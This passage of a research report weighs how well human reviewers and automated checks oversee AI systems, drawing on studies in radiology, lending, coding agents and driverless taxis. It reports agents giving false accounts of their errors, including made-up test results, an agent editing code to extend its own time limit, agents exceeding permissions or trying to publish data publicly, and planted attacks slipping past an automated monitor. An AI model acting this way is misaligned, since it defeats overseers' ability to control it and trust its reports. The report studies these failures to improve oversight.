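Reviewers did harm where the AI was better because it left them few errors to fix and many correct judgments to overturn by mistake. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no judgments about 100 loan applicants and gets 90 right. A reviewer overturns six of the ten wrong judgments but also nine (10%) of the correct ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If the reviewer overturned only 5% of the correct judgments, accuracy would rise to 91.5%.

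If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong judgment as a correct one to improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so. These thresholds apply when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A reviewer who falls short of these thresholds can still be worthwhile when missing an error is much worse than creating one, as with a missed cancer.

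How often a reviewer disagrees with the AI is therefore a poor measure of how much they help. Someone who overrules one judgment in five at random lowers accuracy from 90% to 74%, even though they look vigilant.

### Overseers of a discriminatory system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether overseers can tell good AI advice from bad in hiring and lending, where the law often relies on them. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI, which discriminated, or one programmed to be fair.

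The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in an earlier account of the project that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that people's choices reflected their own preferences just as much with an AI as without one. Some of those preferences were discriminatory too, so an employer who adds a person to correct a biased system has to consider how biased that person is.

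The overseer's task in the experiment is also difficult, because a single recommendation to hire one applicant over another usually has some respectable reason behind it and rarely looks discriminatory. The pattern shows only in a review of many decisions, as it does when an agent refuses refunds more often in one district. The result is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, but much weaker evidence about errors that a reviewer can see in a single file.

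### Risk scores in criminal justice

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar result with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked online workers to make these predictions with and without a score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the score's. Human involvement also failed to remove bias, because people raised their estimates more in response to the scores for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

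The participants were not judges, and they had only a short written description of each defendant. A later article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment that gave people more help, letting them work with an algorithm over several rounds and explaining how it worked, but they did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. The same article mentions child welfare experts in Britain who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than practice with the tool.

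In a randomised trial of real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and no score in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used data from the same trial and found that the score did not make the judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature more accurate. It also estimated that replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions less accurate.

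This result favours human decisions more than Green and Chen's experiments do, and it comes from a courtroom. But the score did not decide any hearings alone in the trial, so the result for the score alone is an estimate. Any comparison of this kind has to work around missing information, because nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have missed a court date. The score was also simple, so even if a judge did better than it, we would learn little about how the judge compares with a stronger system.

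### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

The clearest measurement of automation bias in skilled reviewers comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. In it, 27 radiologists checked 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer and rated how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but the experimenters had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

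| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. If we weight the two columns accordingly, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The first two groups therefore did worse than if the hospital had accepted every suggestion, and the very experienced group did only slightly better.

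Those totals depend on an error rate the experimenters chose, and a real system would be wrong less often. The comparison also doesn't show what the same radiologists would have concluded about those 12 images without any suggestion. Some may have been hard cases they would have got wrong anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* filled that gap with a smaller study. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. These figures are rough because each group had only three readers, but they fit the pattern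 in Dratsch's experiment, and here the AI's marks probably caused the drop in normal ratings.

Experienced reviewers can do worse with software than without it. The Transmitter recounts a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who used software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. The software was probably weaker than they were on those images, so they had the most to lose from using it.

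AI can also make radiologists relax. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support took 13 seconds for each examination instead of 21. They raised far fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they found fell by 7%. An employer who looked only at speed and false alarms would not notice this drop in detection. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

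### Experts working with a current agent

All the experiments on radiologists and risk scores used narrow systems that gave a rating or a mark. A modern agent can argue for its view and makes many choices on the way to a result. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how much these differences affect experts. They focused on *judgment calls*, decisions on which the evidence supports more than one reasonable answer, because these are the decisions people expect to keep for themselves as AI takes over routine work.

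In an experiment reported in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate whether an advisory service made farms more productive and then recommend extending or ending it. The analysis involved four methodological choices, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost and whether to count large farms more heavily than small ones.

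Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data were clearly against it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The experts sided with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin would have matched their own preference half the time. Experts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the other. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In their explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

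These results differ from automation bias in that both options were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by following the agent. Some participants may also have thought the choice unimportant. The agent improved the parts of the work that can be right or wrong. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that wants a sound analysis therefore has good reason to use the agent, but it shouldn't count the analyst's approval as a second opinion.

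The results also support checking the earlier stages, not just the final recommendation. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a modest effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its leanings on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would therefore have come too late to affect most of what determined it. However, these experts were present at every stage and had the authority and skill to depart from the agent's leanings, but mostly followed them.

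The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. The cooperative was fictional, so nobody's reputation depended on the answer. A random leaning is also stronger than what a user would ordinarily meet if the agent presented both sides. But these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large effect on the four choices. If many organisations consult the same model, the effect could also make experts appear to have reached the same view independently when they haven't.

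Experts sometimes scrutinise agents more closely than other people do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used an agent to complete a test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. Their skill helped with errors that can be found by examining the output, but in the farming study, where no option was wrong, more experience and better education did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

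### One radiologist instead of two

By contrast, in one very large trial, hospitals reduced human review and patients did at least as well. Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The radiologists also saw the software's findings.

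Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women recalled by mistake | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

The middle row, which shows cancers that appeared between two screenings, is the most important. Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings were either missed by the programme or grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. If reduced human review had let serious cancers through, this number should have risen. It was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to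 an 18% increase, so the difference could be chance. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse, but it does not prove that it prevents these cancers.

The trial reduced human review, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and two still read the riskiest. In this report's terms, it compares two forms of human oversight, one of which uses software to decide which mammograms get a second reading. It is the strongest evidence for using reviewers' time selectively, but it provides no direct evidence about removing radiologists entirely. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each.

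Other studies estimate how well the AI performs alone, but only by running it on old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, while the reader cleared 95.2%, a difference of nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. When the AI replaced the second of two readers in a simulation, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

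A radiologist who simply approved this system's judgments would therefore add nothing, and one who often overruled it might do harm. But tests on old images can't show how radiologists would behave alongside the AI. When the team tried the system at 12 working sites, it scored images differently and needed recalibration. Somebody has to notice such a shift, and that is hard for a person who reads one mammogram at a time.

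A second human reader also improves detection. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covered 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader found 63.7% of cancers. Two readers, with a third opinion when they disagreed, found 73.9%, with no more false alarms. If the two readers had missed cancers independently and followed up everything that either flagged, they would have found about 87%. They found fewer partly because two people trained in the same way overlook the same faint signs, and partly because the third opinion sometimes dismisses a cancer that one reader had spotted. Replacing one of two similar readers with something that makes different mistakes can therefore raise detection, even if the replacement is no more accurate.

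### When a reviewer makes the decision more accurate

A reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't has the best chance of correcting it. The bail trial may be an example, since the risk score used a short list of facts, such as age and criminal record, while the judge also heard from the lawyers and saw the defendant. A clerk who can phone a loan applicant about a strange gap in their income has the same advantage. If the clerk has just the AI's rating and the form the AI read, they can improve on the rating only by reading the form better than the AI did.

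Judging cases better than AI is becoming harder as AI improves, but a reviewer doesn't need to be more accurate overall, only on the cases the AI gets wrong. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified images with 67% accuracy and an AI with 75%. The AI had also learned to predict how well people would do on each image, and it left them the images on which it predicted they would do better. Together they reached 84%. Because the AI divided the work, people never had to decide whether to trust its suggestions.

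Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance like this, too few for a firm conclusion. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without. They call this result exploratory because such experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. It is consistent with the Swedish trial, where software determined which images most needed review by a second person.

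When people review a case that an AI has already judged, it matters whether they see the AI's result before or after making their own judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites a Swedish study in which two radiologists recorded their own readings before seeing the AI's result. A mammogram went to a joint discussion if either radiologist or the AI found it suspicious. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone, and it kept the AI from influencing anyone's first reading.

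People sometimes abandon their own judgment after seeing an AI's, even if they recorded theirs first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, looked at the AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, as a second reader is meant to do. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they were reassured without looking again. In the farming study, experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

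Recording a reviewer's judgment before they see the AI's is still useful. An employer can compare it with the reviewer's final judgment to see how often the AI changed their mind and, if the correct answer later becomes known, whether the change was an improvement. Without the first judgment, the employer can't distinguish a reviewer who agreed with the AI after checking from one who agreed because they gave up.

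The AI could also advise only when its advice is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) compared several ways of advising people who were predicting the risk posed by 50 defendants. One group made each prediction before seeing the algorithm's. For another, the algorithm used the person's own prediction to determine whether to give advice. People predicted better with this selective advice than when they always received advice.

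A loan officer who judges each file before seeing the AI's rating spends as long on it as if there were no AI, so the bank gets a better check but saves no labour. The bank can reasonably accept that where a mistake would ruin somebody, or on a random sample of files to measure how accurate its AI and its reviewers are. For ordinary files, it is cheaper to have the reviewer see the rating first, but the bank should expect that person to agree with it most of the time, including when it is wrong.

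## Records of systems in everyday use

Records of ordinary use cover far more work than any experiment, and they involve real files and passengers. But the people in them mostly chose how closely to supervise, and for which tasks. Those who supervised loosely may have had few accidents because their work was safer. Many of these records also include only the failures that somebody noticed.

### How programmers answer permission prompts

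Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of how careful they were, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect overseer approves 99% of them. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many requests users should have refused.

Comparing permission requests with plans is more informative. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. A permission request interrupts other work to show a single command. The difference suggests that people do exercise judgment when the question is worth their attention. However, a rejected plan doesn't always contain an error, since the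 user may just prefer another approach. Users also were not randomly assigned to see plans, and those who work with plans may be more careful than the rest.

Many users had also limited the prompts or switched them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some of these rules, for example, let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files just as a delete command can. Prompts were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

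The product asked for human approval by default, but a quarter of sessions began with no approval step. When every action requires approval, some overseers who have their own deadlines and a way to avoid the requirement will probably do so. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted automated review because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

### Harm in flagged sessions

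Anthropic also compared how much harm got past each kind of review. Its safety system flags some sessions for a closer look. Anthropic took sessions flagged in May and June 2026, only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had an AI model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10:

- **Severity.** A 0 meant a reversible change confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database. A 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.
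- **Explicitness.** This scale measured how clearly the user had asked for the action, to separate the agent's own mistakes from harm the user had requested.

Anthropic found harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved Claude Code sessions and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where review is automated. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

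These are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 4,000 of the automated ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 96 automated ones would have contained serious harm, and auto mode would have been more dangerous. The real numbers might equally make auto mode look better than the published shares do. Publishing the number of harmful sessions per thousand of all sessions in each mode would largely settle which is more dangerous.

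Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. Programmers who preferred to review high-stakes changes themselves would have put their most dangerous work under manual approval. More harm would then have turned up there even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The other two limits seem less serious. The accounts that share their data may not include companies with especially sensitive code, so the result might not hold for them. The grading model could be wrong about what a user wanted, but such errors would create a false gap only if they were more common in one kind of session.

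The session data are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the experiment with 1,053 testers. That experiment avoids their main defects because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands. Together, the two sources make it likely that automated review stops more harm than routine clicking does in programming work. Neither source compares automated review with an overseer who has time and a readable request, or includes the sessions that ran with no review.

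Automated review stops some real mistakes in daily use but misses others. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked the attempt. But when the safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in records of real coding work, auto mode missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were built to find its weak points, so the miss rate on ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

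### From approving to interrupting

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, looked at how people's supervision changes with experience. New users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, it was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one user instruction) compared with 5% for beginners, according to jc-aiwiki's summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

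Users seem to be moving from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the system and step in when needed. Some of the rise in interruptions is probably due to users switching off approval prompts, since they can then object to an action only by interrupting.

The study compared users with different amounts of experience and did not assign anyone to a way of working. People whose agents had caused trouble may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the satisfied users in the experienced group. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study's text, includes Anthropic's own caution that part of the change may just be users setting up the product as they like it, since the default required approval of every action.

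Interrupting works only while somebody is watching. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The interruption rate counts only the times a user stepped in, so it doesn't measure how many errors users missed while doing something else.

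### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from pages where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. They describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

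Of the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwritten files, 39% deleted files and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to undo. The premise that stopping a failure is easier than repairing it therefore holds for many of these cases, though not all.

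In 68% of the cases where the agents' reaction to their own mistakes is known, they carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, they gave a false account, for instance by making up test results. An overseer who relies on an agent's summary would miss the damage in such cases.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the user got a prompt that gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This similarity does not show that switching prompts off adds hardly any risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and people choose whether to post about a loss. Someone who had disabled the safeguards might be too embarrassed to do so.

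Users spotted the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known, but the same selection affects this figure, because people can't report damage they never found. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the affected user remained unaware.

The paper's proposed remedy is a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them, so the user can review a whole session at once and still stop any of it. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user when an agent tries to access a sensitive file. In tests, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and users could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. The system's inventors ran these trials, and nobody has yet reported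 how people review such batches after months of use. Someone who approves 97% of single requests might approve batches at the same rate.

### What developers watch, and what they miss

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers, who supervised their agents in four ways. They set limits and instructions before giving the agent a task, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. The first two happen before the agent starts work, so counts of approvals and interruptions leave out much of the supervision that people do. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some relied on tests to show that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still have defects.

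The 18 people interviewed and 115 surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* judged each request by how much damage the action could do, whether it fitted the task, and whether the agent was working in a test environment or a live one. They were most reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, actions that needed special privileges, and destructive actions. They had arrived at this selective, risk-based oversight on their own. They were also unsure what agents did out of sight, which limited how well they could identify the risky actions.

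Neither study chose its participants at random. Both relied largely on the researchers' professional contacts, and the first deliberately recruited heavy users. Its researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected. A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7%. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people post about whatever annoys or surprises them, and the model was set to avoid false alarms even though it then missed about a third of real cases. The team sorted the failures into 23 types, such as overstepping the user's permission or misreporting what the agent had done.

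They then described the failures to 73 experienced users, who rated how serious each would be and how easy it would be to notice. The failures users rated most serious were also those they rated hardest to notice. If the users are right, an overseer's catch rate for all errors will overstate how much harm the overseer prevents, because the errors caught are disproportionately minor. In the inequality from the formal models, *d* would fall as *H* rises.

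These are opinions, and no one measured which failures the users would have caught. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who had only read about it. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can report experiencing a failure only if they noticed it, so this group would give higher ratings even if they had learned nothing.

Users also mention, without prompting, that close supervision slows them down. One Reddit user complained of supervising an agent so constantly that the job took several times longer than it would have without the agent.

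### A biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. The laboratory's staff test agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot. They run the agents under fixed conditions without watching them work, then examine the results, logs and failures.

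Some results looked finished, but closer review showed that they depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. This matters even when the number is right, because other researchers can trust a result only if they can see how it was reached. Passi and Singh give a similar example from Sakana AI, a company that tested an agent for automating research in 2024. When the agent's experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results would not have known that the agent had ignored a rule.

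Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the system and the power to change what it does. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to provide both. They regard human oversight as always necessary but recommend stopping the agent for review at selected points, since reviewing every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

The laboratory is a single site with unusually expert staff, and its job is to look for failures, which most users of agents have no time to do. The fieldwork can show how an error can go unnoticed in a finished result, but not how often this happens. The fieldwork is also less independent of the other studies than it looks, because Samir Passi co-authored both *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and the interview study of 17 developers. Agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker evidence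 than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### Taxis without a driver

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of an AI system making decisions that could hurt people with nobody checking each one. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the institute's result.

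| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, no driver | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The figures for serious injury imply about three such crashes, where human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58.

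Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers depends on the human benchmark, which the company builds from police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are thought to go unreported. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier.

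The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk, tired and distracted ones, and many drive older cars with fewer safety features. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars led to 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

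Companies must report even small bumps that no ordinary driver would take to the police, so to make the comparison fair, IIHS kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo did better than human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, but 4% worse in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS has no stake in Waymo, so this agreement makes the large reduction credible. Neither analysis covers enough miles to show much about deaths alone.

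Nobody assigned journeys at random to Waymo or to human drivers. A more important limitation for the question of oversight is that the comparison is with people who drive, not people who supervise the same software. It shows that a driverless Waymo is safer than a typical human driver on these streets, but not whether a safety driver in each car would make it safer still. IIHS counted 89 Waymo crashes, 25 of which happened while a person was supervising, but it doesn't give the crash rate for supervised miles that would help answer this.

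A supervisor may not add much. IIHS notes that ordinary cars with partial automation, whose drivers must stay ready to take over, bring their own risks because the job is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash had the same task.

### The staff who answer the cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car's software sends them a question when it meets something unusual, and it can use or reject their answer. This is selective oversight in which the system picks the cases, so mistakes the software doesn't detect aren't sent to a person.

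Remote staff can also make things worse. One morning in January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

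Without the wrong answer, the car might have stayed where it was. But errors by remote staff can't fully explain the problem with buses. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

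Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in to help their self-driving cars, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed such advice. Without public figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's safety record comes from software that rarely needs help or from software and people working closely together.

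Waymo's favourable crash rates come from ordinary streets, so they don't show how safe its taxis are on freeways. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred the taxis from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* recounts that three had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Within days of the ban, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the construction-zone incidents. Because the cars share software, a fault can affect all of them at once, as can a successful repair.

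### An eye test without a doctor

In medicine, the best-known system that works without a clinician is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed its sale in 2018. Staff can use it in an ordinary doctor's surgery, and no specialist has to confirm the result. It either tells them to refer the patient to an eye doctor or advises another test in 12 months.

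The trial behind that decision, by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, both above thresholds the team had set in advance. At those rates, if 100 people in a group of 1,000 had more than mild disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 people without it to a specialist unnecessarily.

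Every participant received both the system's result and an expert reading, so the trial measured accuracy well. But it didn't randomly assign anyone to have a clinician check the system's result, so it can't show what such a check would add.

The arrangement includes some human oversight, because an eye doctor sees everyone with a positive result and corrects the false alarms. The only errors that go unreviewed are missed cases, and because the disease usually develops slowly, the next annual test will often find them in time. The same miss rate would be intolerable for a condition that could blind someone within a week.

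### Which conditions made this acceptable

The taxis and the eye test have narrower tasks than most coding agents. The eye test answers one question about one disease. Waymo's cars drive on streets the company has already mapped, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) give this limit as a reason not to generalise from the cars' safety record. A coding agent might be asked to do almost anything a computer can, so no test covers more than a small part of its work.

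Both systems were also tested against a standard before the human was removed. Waymo assesses each new version of its software against set criteria that it writes itself. The makers of the eye test had to satisfy a regulator, which is a stronger safeguard.

Driverless cars and the eye test both have a safe way to stop. Several of the companies that Markey's office questioned said that a car that loses touch with remote staff will typically pull over. The eye test can send a patient to a specialist when the photographs are unreadable. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database, however, may leave it in a worse state than if it had carried on or never begun. File systems that hold changes for review would give coding agents something closer to a safe way to stop.

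Finally, outsiders can count at least some of the failures. American law requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors don't, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS's president considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion. It is still much stronger than what exists for coding agents, where the public evidence consists of complaints that people chose to post and figures that a manufacturer chose to release.

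The refund agent could meet most of these conditions. Its task is narrow, and it can give up safely by holding a payment and passing the case to a clerk. The shop could check a random sample of refunds each week and compare the agent's error rate with that of clerks working alone, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. If the agent's error rate were clearly lower over many thousands of refunds, the shop would have good grounds for letting it handle similar refunds without a clerk watching. The shop would have to test the agent again before letting it handle refunds for jewellery.

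## Incidents with and without an overseer

After an automated system does serious harm, investigators can often reconstruct what happened in much more detail than ordinary records allow. Their reports help establish whether a person could have prevented the harm at some stage, which crash rates and approval counts do not show. Two of the best-documented cases involve fairly simple programs that governments used to accuse people of owing money. They predate today's AI agents, but they show what happens when a program applies a mistaken rule thousands of times.

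### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. The program decided some cases alone. It opened others and then passed them to an investigator. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings of both kinds that nobody had appealed, which allows a rare comparison of one system with and without human involvement. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

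| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
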